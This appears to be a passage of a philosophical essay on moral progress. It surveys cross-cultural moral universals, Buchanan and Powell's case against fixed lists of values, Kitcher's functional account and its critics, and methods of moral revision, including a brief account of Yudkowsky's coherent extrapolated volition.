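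### What nearly every society praises

Values might also be fixed in the sense that people everywhere have always shared some of them. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested this with descriptions of 60 societies by anthropologists and other observers. They chose societies from six world regions, and each society had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material about it. Their theory is that morality consists of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, so they looked for seven kinds of cooperative conduct and checked whether people in each society thought them good or bad.

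They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of them coded every paragraph, and a third person who didn't know the hypothesis coded the relevant ones. The paragraphs contained 962 moral judgments of the seven kinds of conduct, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a Pacific island group, where one observer reported that people admired open theft as a sign of fearlessness.

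| Conduct | Societies with evidence that people thought it good (of 60) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 90% |
| Helping relatives | 47 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 73% |
| Returning favours and avenging injuries | 43 | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 58% |
| Being brave | 32 | 53% |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 9 | 15% |

The low figure for fairness is partly due to strict coding, which excluded general praise for sharing. Some values may also be missing only because nobody wrote about them, since better-documented societies tended to show more of the seven values.

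Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to another 196 societies, for a total of 256. They listed words connected with keeping or breaking each kind of norm and counted them in the descriptions by computer. Most of the seven values again appeared in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and ways of making a living. Counting words is cruder than careful reading, but the results agreed with the earlier coding well enough for the team to treat the method as valid.

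These results are hard to reconcile with strong claims about moral variety. The relativist philosopher Jesse Prinz wrote in 2007 that "it is difficult to find examples of moral universals." Curry and colleagues, who quote him, found seven good candidates. But their method made disagreement hard to find, because coders counted a mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval. In a published comment, the psychologist Paul Bloom said he was unsure what evidence would refute the theory. He also pointed out that people everywhere have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead, which have no obvious connection with cooperation.

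The greater problem for identifying moral progress is that the shared values are so general. Curry and colleagues noticed that some societies seemed to put family above group while others did the reverse, and that some required revenge where others preferred to keep the peace. Societies also differed over who could own what, and some allowed people to own other people. A slaveholder who recovered a runaway was enforcing respect for property. The British Parliament was also respecting property when it compensated slave owners and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. No one could tell from a fixed list of these seven values that abolition was an improvement.

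Curry and colleagues have a partial answer. They predict that people will rank the seven values according to the problems of cooperation they face, so that fairness to strangers matters more where people often deal with strangers. This would explain why rankings differ, and it may help people choose rules that suit their circumstances. But it wouldn't show that a ranking suited to a slave-owning society is morally worse.

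Sauer argues against moral realism by claiming that people in different cultures and periods have agreed about morality all along, so there is no convergence for moral truths to explain. He is right about general themes, but people have disagreed about practices. Supporters and opponents of slavery in Parliament could all praise fairness and still vote against each other. Huemer's argument has to rest on changes in what people permitted, because universal approval of fairness or loyalty does little to support it.

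### Circles that shrank

Moral concern has narrowed in some ways as well as expanded. Many societies recognised duties to ancestors, spirits or sacred animals that most of their descendants no longer recognise. Singer can explain this without changing his principle. If spirits don't exist and the dead no longer have interests, people who stopped making offerings corrected a factual mistake.

Abortion is a harder case. In the surveys, growing acceptance of abortion counts as a move towards emancipative values, while its opponents see the same change as withdrawing protection from the unborn. Equal consideration requires people to weigh the interests of a fetus if it has any, but doesn't settle when a fetus begins to have interests or whether a future life counts as an interest.

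Nazi Germany stripped Jewish citizens of rights they had held for decades and then murdered them. A realist can call this a terrible departure from an unchanging standard, and such clear verdicts are one of the main attractions of realism. Hopster objects that realism does little to explain why the persecution happened, because saying that bias clouded the Nazis' judgment adds hardly anything to the historian's account. This objection counts against Huemer's use of moral truth to explain history, but it doesn't weaken the realist's verdict.

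### Does the present always win?

Someone who judges the past by present values will usually conclude that things have improved. The philosopher Charles Larmore has considered the worry that what people call progress, in science as well as morality, may only be change toward the standards they hold now. In Prinz's relativist version, abolition is an improvement by modern values but may be a decline by a Roman slaveholder's values, and no further moral standard can decide between them. Prinz does allow people to compare moral systems in other ways, such as by how consistent they are.

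Huemer avoids the simplest form of the charge, because a person can observe that societies have become more liberal without assuming that liberal values are correct, just as a historian can observe that they have become less religious. But the assumption enters later in his argument. A seventeenth-century bishop could have seen the same trends as an equally coherent decline in obedience and piety, and might have explained them by human sinfulness.

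To break the tie, Huemer argues that illiberal beliefs look like the products of bias. People have obvious selfish reasons to think their own group superior or to approve of taking other people's land, and liberal values go against these reasons. This argument works well for slavery and conquest, but less well for sexual freedom or weaker duties to elderly parents, where the bishop could say that modern people believe what is convenient for them.

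Sauer sees no reason to think that judgments of progress are especially unreliable. A defender of progress can also answer the charge of circularity by pointing out that later standards grew out of earlier ones through complaint and experience. Someone who gives up chess for poker can't claim to have become a better chess player, because the two games have different aims. Moral change has rarely been such a complete break. Opponents of slavery appealed to a Golden Rule that slaveholders also accepted, and Pierre Bayle argued for toleration by appealing to the fairness that persecutors expected for themselves. Michele Moody-Adams similarly describes moral progress as a deeper understanding of concepts people already have.

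This reply shows that people did more than exchange one arbitrary set of values for another. It doesn't prove that they improved, because a series of understandable steps can also lead to something worse. Augustine first opposed using force against dissenting Christians and later defended it, and he too had reasons, scripture and experience to draw on. A critic at either end of such a series can say that it led in the wrong direction.

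People need further evidence to tell the two directions apart, such as a strong preference for one arrangement among those who have lived under both and were free to say so. Enslaved people fled to the free states, and free workers did not ask to be slaves. Women in many countries have campaigned for the vote, but no large group of women has campaigned to give it up. Such comparisons rely partly on the values of the people who made the choices, not only on a modern observer's. They still assume that the preferences of the people affected matter, which is close to Singer's principle. A slaveholder could deny this without contradicting himself, so the argument is still circular, though the circle is wider and easier to defend.

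### What would follow if Huemer were right

If Huemer's argument succeeded completely, it would show that a correct moral standard exists and that people have moved closer to it, but not that anyone now has it. Huemer says that the precise or complete moral truth may still be unknown, and that perhaps only a small minority of moral beliefs amount to knowledge. His confidence is mostly about what people know not to do, such as keeping slaves, torturing suspects or attacking others to take their land.

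His explanation of progress even gives a reason not to freeze current values. If Locke's contemporaries had permanently adopted his view of toleration, their standard would have been better than what most of them believed, but it would still have denied toleration to atheists. If reformers can see only a little further than their own society, today's best list of values probably contains a mistake as serious as Locke's, and the people who wrote it are unlikely to know what it is.

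## The case against fixing the content of morality

Buchanan and Powell turn the suspicion that today's best list of values contains a serious mistake into a general argument against "determinate fixed content" accounts of moral progress. These accounts, of which a fixed list of values is the clearest example, equate moral progress with better compliance with norms that people believe they can already state.

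### Why any present list is probably wrong somewhere

People have often been wrong about some part of morality, and Buchanan and Powell see no reason to think that the causes of these mistakes have gone away. Psychologists still find that people reason towards conclusions they want and hold on to false beliefs after seeing them corrected. So anyone who writes a list of moral values today has probably included an error or left something out.

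Even a very good list of values may well contain an error. Suppose a list has 20 items, and its writers have a 95 per cent chance of being right about each one, independently of the others. They then have a 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, chance of being right about all 20. Real errors tend to come in groups, since a person who thinks women can't reason will be wrong about schooling, voting and property at once. The chance of a flawless list is therefore higher than 36 per cent, but a flawed list will usually contain several errors.

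Someone who is probably wrong about some moral question can still be almost certain that slavery is wrong. Buchanan and Powell need some such certainty too, because they could not say that earlier people made moral mistakes without trusting their own judgment of at least some cases. Their argument gives people a reason not to treat their list of values as finished, but no reason to doubt every value on it equally.

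Even if moral realism is true, people could safely fix a list of values only if they could now recognise every moral truth, and their ancestors' record of moral error makes this very unlikely. Constructivists have at least as much reason for doubt, because they must estimate what ideal reasoning would produce and how far their own reasoning falls short of it. In 1750, for example, a committee of educated men might have thought their discussions nearly ideal without noticing that no women took part.

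A defender of a fixed list of values could call the list provisional. Buchanan and Powell reply that the account would still assume, among other things, that valid norms stay valid when institutions change. They suggest, for example, that a norm against having children outside marriage might on balance be worth keeping in an unjust society that gives poor single mothers no support. If so, the norm could lose its justification once the society began to support them, even though nobody had been mistaken about it before.

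They also reject the assumption that all moral progress consists of complying better with norms. Under that assumption, adding a newly recognised wrong, such as sexual harassment, to a list of norms would not count as progress, because the addition doesn't improve compliance with the old list. A defender could count good revisions as progress too, but would then need a standard for telling good revisions from bad ones, which the list doesn't contain.

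### Is the alternative empty?

Buchanan and Powell recognise several kinds of moral progress and treat their account of them as open to revision. They expect critics to complain that this approach "purchases humility at the price of vacuity". Such a critic might instead define progress as movement towards an ideal society.

One argument against fixing the content of morality builds on Gaus's doubts about distant ideals. If the ideal is close to the present society, people can judge it fairly well, but it probably reflects that society's prejudices. If the ideal is distant, such as a society in which everyone loves everyone else equally and the economy runs on goodwill, nobody knows whether its parts could coexist, whether people would flourish in it, or whether getting halfway there would be worse than never starting. A vaguer ideal avoids both problems, but it gives no guidance until somebody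 fills in the details, which brings back the same dilemma.

Utilitarians and Kantians might say they already have a single standard. Buchanan and Powell reply that nobody has yet derived every part of morality, including the virtues and moral status, from either the principle of utility or the idea of a rational will.

These replies show that the alternatives also have serious problems, but that alone doesn't make a provisional conception informative. Any content it has comes from the ten kinds of progress in their typology and their account of when to trust a moral judgment. They think people who judge under good conditions can confidently identify some past progress.

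Buchanan and Powell argue that people can best tell whether human rights are an improvement in a society that has already partly realised them, because only there can everyone show what they are capable of. People in societies without these rights, who most need to make the judgment, are therefore in the worst position to make it. A defender of an unjust society could also misuse this argument by claiming that outsiders would approve of its rules if they lived under them.

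Humility also has a practical justification, since people have committed terrible crimes in the name of moral progress. But people who make only small, safe changes may leave the deepest injustices in place. Buchanan and Powell think this risk is usually worth taking if society listens seriously to disadvantaged people and tolerates bold experiments in living.

### Kitcher's account of progress without a destination

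Kitcher tries to say more about what progress is without describing where it leads. He treats ethics as a "social technology" and compares it with transport. People first wanted to reach places more quickly and easily. Cars and aircraft helped, but also created a need for roads, traffic signals, driver training and insurance. Engineers met these needs as they arose, without first imagining a perfect transport system.

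In his account, the original function of ethics was to remedy altruism failures, and people's attempts to carry out that function gave ethics further, "derived" functions. For example, if a band agrees that everyone should have enough to eat, it has a reason to produce more food. Its members divide up the work and train for special roles, and after many generations people want to develop their talents as well as eat. Ethics then gains the function of widening the range of lives open to people. A change is progress if it enables people to carry out these functions more fully or more efficiently.

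One of Kitcher's examples of moral progress is a change in an ancient law of retaliation. At first, when a man killed the child of another man of his rank, the authorities put the killer's own child to death. Later, they punished the killer instead. Another example is the shift from condemning all sex between people of the same sex to judging relationships by the attitudes the partners express.

Functions can conflict. Faster travel can be more dangerous, and a community that focuses on its most talented members may neglect the rest. Suppose a town scores 5 for meeting everyone's needs and 5 for the range of lives open to its people, and it is considering three reforms.

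| Reform | Meeting everyone's needs | Range of lives |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 5 |
| Dig better wells | 7 | 5 |
| Cut poor relief to pay for an academy for the gifted | 3 | 9 |
| Close the music school to pay for more poor relief | 8 | 3 |

A strict rule would count a reform as progress only if neither score fell, so only the wells would qualify. A lax rule would accept any reform that raised either score, so all three would. Kitcher rejects both rules and wants people to compare whole packages of gains and losses. One way to do this is to give meeting needs a weight of *w* and the range of lives a weight of 1 − *w*. The town then starts at 5 whatever the weights are. The academy is an improvement if

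3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) > 5, so *w* < 2/3,

and closing the music school is an improvement if

8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) > 5, so *w* > 0.4.

Someone who sets *w* at 0.3 will approve of the academy and want to keep the music school, while someone who sets it at 0.8 will want the reverse. Kitcher uses no numbers, but he proposes emphasizing the original function again, while also giving everyone an equal chance to have a worthwhile life.

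Kitcher also defines moral truth in terms of progress, whereas many philosophers define moral progress as getting closer to moral truth. On his definition, "lying is wrong" is true if people adopted the rule against lying in a progressive change and would keep it through an endless series of further progressive changes.

Braddock and Rosenberg asked what would happen to moral truths if people's circumstances changed dramatically. In *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, Kitcher (2012) replies that he expects a few vague rules to survive, such as telling the truth and not starting violence. He argues that honesty will survive as long as people live together and need information from one another, because lying will generally remain an altruism failure. He adds that fully self-sufficient angels would have no ethical project at all.

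The surviving rules would be a short fixed list that could not settle much. They would have exceptions, and Kitcher thinks people might make progress forever without settling all the hard cases. Nobody can observe an endless series of changes, so anyone who calls a rule true in his sense is predicting that it will survive. Kitcher also allows that some moral questions may have no true answer, because two traditions could keep improving without ever agreeing.

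### Who sets the weights?

In *Deus Ex Machina*, O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues accept that progress is improvement on an existing state. But they object that when functions conflict, Kitcher can call a change progressive only by relying on values he has not justified. In the town example, nothing in the history of ethics determines *w*.

Kitcher supports his emphasis on the original function by arguing that his proposals fit together and continue the project that early humans began. O'Connor and colleagues find neither point sufficient. A harsh, simple code can be coherent, and people have to start from the practices they inherited whether or not those practices deserve to continue. People approve of the end of slavery because it fits the values they care about most, not because it made their ethical practice more coherent or kept it close to tradition. O'Connor and colleagues think people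 should defend those values with ordinary moral reasons and accept that the history of ethics gives the values no extra authority.

Kitcher replies that people always begin with a mixture of factual beliefs and moral commitments and revise it as they learn more, much as chemists gradually abandoned the theory of phlogiston. He says his critics wrongly suppose that he has to derive values from bare facts, the step that David Hume questioned. In his view, coherence only helps people choose between ways to proceed, and they must decide collectively how much weight to give each consideration.

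This is a reasonable answer to Hume's problem, but accepting it means accepting much of what O'Connor and colleagues wanted to establish. A person who knows the functions of ethics and all the relevant facts still can't tell which changes are progressive when those functions conflict, so many disputed cases remain open unless the functions' relative weights are also fixed.

### Which function did ethics begin with?

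Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, accuses Kitcher of switching between two versions of the original function. In one version, people remedy altruism failures to avoid the resulting quarrels and other social costs. In the other, remedying the failures is itself the goal. A ruler who flogs hungry people for complaining might reduce quarrelling without feeding anyone, which would count as success only under the first version.

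The two versions coincided in small bands. On Kitcher's account, every adult in a band could threaten to stop cooperating, so keeping the peace required taking everyone's wishes into account. In a large unequal society, powerful people can avoid most of the costs of ignoring the weak, and Buchanan asks why ethics would still have the function of responding to everyone. Even if it did, very unequal norms could serve that function, because a community can take everyone's wishes into account while giving some people's hardly any weight. He adds that under human rights, people matter even if they can't help or threaten others, and he thinks only people's ability to reason about their norms and revise them could explain the change to this view. He calls this the "open-ended normativity" of ethics.

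Kitcher replies that the problem was always people's limited responsiveness to one another. He regards quarrels as symptoms of this problem, which, like some infections, needs treatment at the source. He concedes that he paid too little attention to moral reasoning, but says he never built a commitment to equal concern into morality's function. Early bands, he says, had to consider everyone because their members needed one another. This answers the charge that he assumed a moral commitment from the outset. It is less clear why people who no longer suffer from such quarrels should keep trying to become more responsive to one another.

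A review of Kitcher's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that his argument needs remedying altruism failures to have been the actual original function of ethics, which a merely possible history can't establish. The reviewer mentions other suggestions, including that norms began as ways for people to eat together without disgusting one another, or to avoid poisons and parasites. If either was the original function, holding it fixed would be of little use for judging slavery.

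In *Function and Truth in Ethics*, Smith concludes that judging morality by the function Kitcher assigns to it would yield the wrong reasons even where it yielded acceptable answers. He argues that Kitcher's theory really makes cooperation the measure of progress. People ignore vast amounts of human and animal pain without cooperating any less. On this reading, relieving an animal's pain would be good only to the extent that ignoring it disturbed cooperation among people, and women would be men's equals only to the extent that unequal treatment caused too much trouble. Kitcher wants wider concern for animals and women, but Smith doubts that the function supports it.

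### Testing values from 1700

The argument about fixed content is easier to assess with values that people actually held. A Boston judge writing a list of values in 1700 could have taken much of it from the Massachusetts legal code of 1641. The code prohibited slavery except for captives taken in just wars and strangers who sold themselves or were sold to the colonists, an exception wide enough to cover the trade in Africans. It punished stealing a person, worshipping any god but the Christian one and sex between men with death, and it forbade cruelty to domestic animals. From the royal charter of 1691, the judge could have added liberty of conscience for all Christians except Catholics.

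The same judge would probably have chosen the Golden Rule as a principle, that people should treat others as they wish to be treated. He could have taken a function from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described moral rules as means of living together in peace.

| Subject | The list | The Golden Rule | Keeping the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery | Permits it for captives and for people sold by others | Condemns it if a slave's wish for freedom counts, but may permit it if only a wish for kind treatment does | Permits it where masters can prevent revolts |
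| Religious freedom | Protects Protestants only | Protects dissenters, unless people would want others to force them out of error | Supports it where persecution leads to war, but not necessarily for a small, weak minority |
| Same-sex relationships | Death for men; no mention of women | Leaves couples alone, unless they ought to want rescue from sin | No objection, unless people believe God will punish the whole community |
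| Animals | Forbids cruelty to domestic animals; permits killing them for food | Applies only if "others" includes animals | Protects them only where cruelty to animals makes people violent towards one another |

The list gives the clearest answers, but most readers today would consider several of them terribly wrong. Its best answer is on animals, a subject on which people still disagree. To get answers from the other two columns, a person in 1700 would have had to make further judgments that neither column supplies.

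The result depends on which list is chosen. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, condemned slavery in a written protest, so they would have produced a better list than the judge. But someone choosing between the two lists in 1700 would have needed a reason to prefer one, and could not have found that reason in either list.

The Golden Rule is the most instructive case because both sides of the slavery debate used it. The Germantown protesters appealed to it, as did Samuel Sewall, a Boston judge who published *The Selling of Joseph* in 1700. According to the Text & Canon Institute, he also cited the biblical ban on stealing people and argued that Noah's curse on Canaan had nothing to do with slavery in his own time. John Saffin, a slaveholder, answered the following year that God had ordained different ranks of people, including some who were slaves from birth. *Moral Debates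 on Slavery*, an encyclopedia article, recounts that many American abolitionists still centred their religious case on the Golden Rule more than a century later. Yet the antislavery tract *Is Slavery Sanctioned by the Bible?* complained that defenders of slavery claimed the right to hold slaves "is founded on the golden rule".

Both sides of the slavery debate could use the golden rule because it doesn't define which wishes are reasonable. If people had to grant every wish they would have in another person's place, a judge would have to release any convict who wanted to go free, an objection Kant raised in 1785. So people count only the wishes they think reasonable. Defenders of slavery could say that a slave might reasonably want food and kindness but not freedom. Their opponents replied that a slave, unlike a convict, had done nothing to deserve captivity. Kitcher makes a similar point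 about the vague demand that moral rules apply to everyone. The eighteenth-century debates were about which exceptions were legitimate, and this demand could not settle that question.

But anyone who applied the Golden Rule and still defended slavery had to explain why a slave's wish for freedom didn't count. Sewall could then attack that explanation, as he did with the curse on Canaan. So the principle made slavery harder to defend, even though many sincere Christians applied it and saw nothing wrong with slavery.

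A more exact principle might do better. In the 1780s, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham judged laws by their effects on happiness and suffering. He condemned slavery, argued in private papers that governments should stop punishing sex between men, and held that animals count because they can suffer. Of the section's four cases, this is the strongest evidence for a fixed principle, since Bentham was well ahead of most of his contemporaries. However, few people in 1700 would have chosen his principle. Buchanan reports the historian J. B. Schneewind's view that Bentham's idea that morality is concerned with happiness was a revolution rather than a reform.

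An exact principle also carries some of the risk of fixing a mistake that a list of specific values does. If only total happiness matters, slavery is wrong only as long as the slaves lose more than everyone else gains. Bentham was confident that they lose more, but many people think slavery would be wrong even if they didn't. Fixing abstract values instead leaves much of the answer to whoever applies them, and principles in between carry some of each risk.

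### Do people deepen concepts they already have?

Moody-Adams (1999), in *The Idea of Moral Progress*, offers the most promising reply to this dilemma. She argues that progress in moral belief means understanding existing moral concepts more deeply, and that progress in practice means putting that deeper understanding into behaviour and institutions. On this view, a person in 1700 could have fixed a concept such as justice without fixing that era's interpretation of it. Later generations would then correct the interpretation while keeping the same value.

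Slavery fits this account well. The Massachusetts code already treated stealing a person as one of the worst crimes, yet it let colonists buy people whom others had stolen. Anyone who understood why the theft was wrong had a reason to condemn the purchase too, so reformers didn't need a new concept to condemn it.

A fixed set of values can explain part of the progress toward religious freedom, since a better understanding of the values Bayle shared with his opponents could lead someone to stop persecuting heretics. Recognizing a right that no ruler may withdraw goes further, and if Nagel is correct, people needed new political ideas to do so.

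The acceptance of same-sex relationships is the hardest change to describe as a deepening of older values. A modern defender can say that people now understand love and faithfulness better and see that neither depends on the partners' sex. But the Boston judge thought chastity ruled such relationships out, and he would say that later generations had abandoned it. They could reply that they had learned what was worth keeping in chastity, but calling the change a "deepening" does not show which description is right.

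People in 1700 already had the concept of cruelty, and later writers on animals extended it. In 1776 the clergyman Humphrey Primatt told his readers to treat a horse as they would want a master to treat them if they were horses. He was clearly drawing out an implication of the Golden Rule that most people had missed. His argument still leaves open whether killing an animal painlessly for food is cruel.

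The blog post *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* disputes the idea that people first gain a moral insight and then put it into practice. *The dynamics of moral progress* argues that beliefs and institutions change together, driven mainly by changes in people's social, economic and epistemic conditions. The aftermath of emancipation supports this view, because many officials learned what freed people meant by freedom only after those people had left the estates. Moody-Adams could accept that practice sometimes changes first and still say that a deeper understanding makes the resulting belief better.

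She has a harder time explaining how people can recognise a deeper understanding. Saffin could claim that he understood justice better than Sewall because he saw how it depended on rank. One reasonable test is whether an interpretation makes exceptions that benefit the people who propose it. Saffin's interpretation fails this test because he owned slaves. The test is less useful against the Boston judge, who gained nothing obvious by condemning sex between men.

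Moody-Adams (2017) argues in *Moral Progress and Human Agency* that the social sources of moral progress are too complicated for anyone to construct a plausible, comprehensive theory to guide action towards it. Someone in 1700 could therefore have been right to stay committed to the concept of cruelty and still have had no way of knowing whether later generations would give up bull-baiting, leather or meat.

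## Fixing a method of revision instead of a list

People who can't write down a reliable list of values might still agree on how to revise the list they have. Physicists have abandoned much of what their predecessors believed in 1700, but they still test predictions against observation, and they trust that method more than most of its results. Four proposals would similarly fix a method for revising ethical values.

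| Method | What people start with | What they do | What they end up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm cases | Past changes they are surest were improvements | Study how those changes came about and look for what they share | A rule for judging or making new changes |
| Ideal conversation | A complaint about how people live together | Work out what well-informed, sympathetic equals would all accept | An answer that stands until somebody raises a new complaint |
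| Correcting the biases of the powerful | A practice, and objections from the people it burdens | Protest until those who benefit have to answer as equals | A revised practice and better conditions for judging the next one |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone's present wishes and ideals | Predict what people would want if they knew more and had grown up farther together | The wishes on which those improved people would agree |

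### Learning from agreed cases

In *Slavery, Carbon, and Moral Progress*, Jamieson (2017) develops an index of moral progress that includes an end to slavery. Changes like this can serve as paradigm cases, examples so clear that they help fix what "moral progress" means. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* treats them as a test that any theory must pass. A theory that implied abolition was a decline would not be a theory of moral progress.

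The philosopher Dan Lowe has proposed studying how people came to hold the moral beliefs that now seem most certain, much as philosophers of science study successful research. Kitcher's cases are the campaigns against slavery, for women's equality and for gay rights. In all three, others began to listen to people they had ignored. An investigator might conclude that listening to other ignored groups will probably lead to further improvements.

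But the same cases fit more than one rule. "Give equal weight to everyone's interests" and "give equal rights to every adult who can reason" both support all three campaigns, but they have different implications for pigs. To choose between them, the investigator would need a case where the rules differ but people agree on the answer, and people tend to disagree about the cases where the rules differ.

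*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* concedes that the successful changes may not share a method either. Footbinding ended through pledges, wounded national pride and probably cheap cloth, while English Protestants learned to tolerate one another partly by uniting against Catholics. Kitcher's advice is to simplify the history and "focus only on the heroes", and he says something like his ideal conversation will then emerge. But simplifying the history this way leaves out much of the evidence against Kitcher's view.

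People also use their existing values to choose their paradigm cases. The Boston judge of 1700 might have picked the Reformation and the conversion of pagans, and he would have learned different lessons from them.

Sometimes no earlier case helps much. In a note to his 2002 paper, Jamieson recalls a schoolmate in Northern California in the early 1960s who was morally outraged by air pollution when most of the other pupils had never heard the term. They thought they lived in paradise and had to strain to see the haze. With her help they came to see it, then to see it as bad, then as a harm, and finally as a moral problem.

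### The ideal conversation

In Kitcher's conversation, someone who wants relief from a situation raises it with the others. If they would agree, under ideal conditions, that it is urgent, they look for a response. They finish when everyone the decision might affect would endorse the same proposal.

In his summary of *The Ethical Project*, Kitcher describes how the participants would deal with conflicting wishes. They first set aside any wish that goes against something they have already agreed on. Then each gives some weight to what the others want. If conflicts remain, they consider how third parties would react to the competing wishes, how others would judge those reactions, and so on. Each person needs what Kitcher calls a "scheme of balancing" to reach an overall view. If they still disagree, they explain their schemes to one another and discuss how well each scheme responds to everyone's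 situation.

Nobody can hold this conversation, because it includes all of humanity and the people who will come later. Kitcher accepts that a real attempt would be a cacophony. He proposes approximating the conversation in small groups of people from dissimilar backgrounds, who must estimate what everyone else would accept. When a question stays open, a group that favours one answer may volunteer to live by it. Others should tolerate the experiment when they think the group's reasoning would be sound if its factual beliefs were true.

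A harder problem arises when people don't complain. Kitcher gives the example of women who have accepted that certain ambitions are not for them. Sympathetic men, hearing no protest, may conclude that nothing is wrong, so the subject never gets discussed. He proposes that societies review such restrictions from time to time, even if nobody has objected. But every society frustrates some wishes, and most of those limits are harmless or necessary. The reviewers have to identify the illegitimate ones, and they can't rely on the judgment of people who have learned not to mind them.

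*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* adds that most people think it is wrong to pass up a moral improvement that would require no sacrifice. Those who hold that the procedure alone makes a change an improvement have to explain why it is wrong never to start the conversation, without appealing to the good results it would have had. The paper leaves open whether anyone can meet this challenge.

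### Making the powerful answer

Anderson starts with people as they are in unequal societies. She argues that white abolitionists used the standard methods of moral philosophy on defenders of slavery and mostly failed to correct the defenders' biases. Part of her explanation, as Buchanan and Powell report it, is that people who gain from an injustice tend to misjudge its victims' abilities and situation. Their power also protects them from having to deal with the victims as equals, and they rarely have to answer claims from people below them.

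On this view, an argument needs to be backed by pressure. Escapes, strikes, petitions and refusals to work make a complaint harder for the powerful to ignore, and they also provide evidence. If a planter believed that freed people could not manage their own affairs, the villages they founded were evidence against him. Each success can also improve later judgments, because people who have gained schooling or a vote can object more effectively to whatever is still wrong.

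This has a clear advantage over Kitcher's conversation, because nobody has to guess what excluded people would say. But people need some way to tell which protesters deserve an answer. After the American Civil War, many white Southerners described themselves as victims of federal tyranny, and their organised and often violent resistance helped to end Reconstruction, the attempt to secure equal rights for freed people. Knowing who held the land and who did the killing largely settles who was oppressing whom, but only for someone who already thinks that black citizens' safety matters as much as white citizens' pride.

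Protest also does nothing for those who can't protest. Animals and future generations depend on others to speak for them, and so do people who have come to accept a subordinate position.

### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as a goal for an AI far more capable than its makers. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together", rather than on the values its programmers happened to hold.

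If a patient asks for a medicine without knowing that it will poison her, a helper who cares about what she wants will refuse to give it to her. Yudkowsky extends this reasoning from missing facts to moral views. In his proposal, an AI would predict how each person's values would change with more knowledge, clearer thought and longer contact with other people. It would then act only where the predicted wishes agree and the prediction is certain enough.

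Each condition in the formula can have more than one result. An inquisitor who became more the person he wished to be might become more zealous. Someone who studied economics before living among the poor might reach different conclusions from someone who studied it afterward. People who grew up farther together as masters and servants would probably want different things from people who did so as equals. Whoever designs the prediction has to make these choices first, and different choices could produce different values.

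### Three improvements that lead back to the start

Suppose a community can live by practice P, Q or R, and its members score each one on three values.

| Practice | Security | Liberty | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose a community values liberty, equality and security but doesn't want to rank them. It adopts a simple method of revision and switches whenever another practice does better on most of these values. It starts with P and moves to Q, which offers more liberty and equality. It then moves to R, which offers more security and equality than Q. But P offers more security and liberty than R, so the community returns to P, even though its method counted each of the three switches as an improvement.

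Fixed weights prevent this. If each value has a set weight, every practice gets a single total, and totals can't run in a circle.

| Weights for security, liberty and equality | P | Q | R | Best practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | P |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 | Q |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.3 | R |
| Equal weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | None |

The drawback is that somebody has to choose the weights, and doing so fixes the priorities among values, which the method was supposed to leave open. Equal weights are also a choice, and they don't help here.

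Condorcet described the same circle in voting in 1785. Suppose a third of the community cares only about security, a third only about liberty and a third only about equality. Then two-thirds will vote for Q over P, two-thirds for R over Q, and two-thirds for P over R.

Kitcher's conversation requires everyone's agreement, so none of these moves would pass, and the community would keep its existing practice. In his later work he also counts a change as progress only if people would keep it through an endless series of further justified changes. That condition correctly excludes all three moves from counting as progress, but it doesn't help to choose between P, Q and R.

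The community could instead forbid a return to any practice it has given up. The practice it ended up with would then depend on where it happened to start. It would stop at R if it started from P, at P if it started from Q, and at Q if it started from R.

The circle depends on a particular pattern of scores. If a fourth practice scored 3 on everything, all three groups would choose it, and if a fifth scored 0 on everything, all three would reject it. Coherent extrapolated volition would give clear answers in both cases, even if greater knowledge left the groups' priorities unchanged. A procedure with no fixed priorities can therefore identify changes that are better in nearly every respect, but it has trouble when people have to give up some of one value to get more of another.

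### Does every method have values built in?

If an enslaved woman takes part in Kitcher's conversation as an equal, and nothing passes without her endorsement, the participants will never approve of anyone owning her. The rule about who takes part mostly determines this result, and a slaveholder in 1750 would have rejected that rule for the same reasons he rejected abolition.

Kitcher openly pairs his method with the ideal that everyone should have a serious and equal chance of a worthwhile life, and says the two have to support each other. He also requires participants to give up certain mistakes, including, in his view, the belief that a divine being tells people what to do. By his own account, most people who have ever lived believed that their ethics came from such an authority, so they could not have joined the conversation without first changing their minds about its most important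 subject.

The other methods also assume values. People who use paradigm cases must already approve of the cases. Anderson assumes that protesters deserve an answer because they have equal standing with the people they accuse. Yudkowsky counts everyone's wishes and assumes that better-informed wishes have more authority than actual ones. Truthfulness is probably the easiest of these values to defend, since any method that relies on evidence needs it. Equal standing is much harder to defend to someone who denies it, and it affects the results most.

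We can test whether such values are really fixed by imagining that a properly conducted conversation decides to exclude some people from all later ones. Inclusion is a fixed value if the participants aren't allowed to decide this; otherwise, the procedure itself can change. Kitcher calls his method a crude first effort and hopes that later generations will refine it, so he doesn't want to fix it completely. But those generations would need some standard for telling a refinement from a corruption, and almost anyone who found his method attractive would see a rule that permitted exclusion as a corruption.

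Inclusion, truthfulness and equal standing are therefore a fixed set of values, though a small and abstract one, closer to Singer's equal consideration of interests than to a list of approved practices. In practice, however, an official can apply Singer's principle alone, with mistaken ideas about what other people want, as many did after emancipation. A procedure that requires officials to ask the people concerned is more likely to expose such mistakes.

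### Norms for AI without a shared ethics

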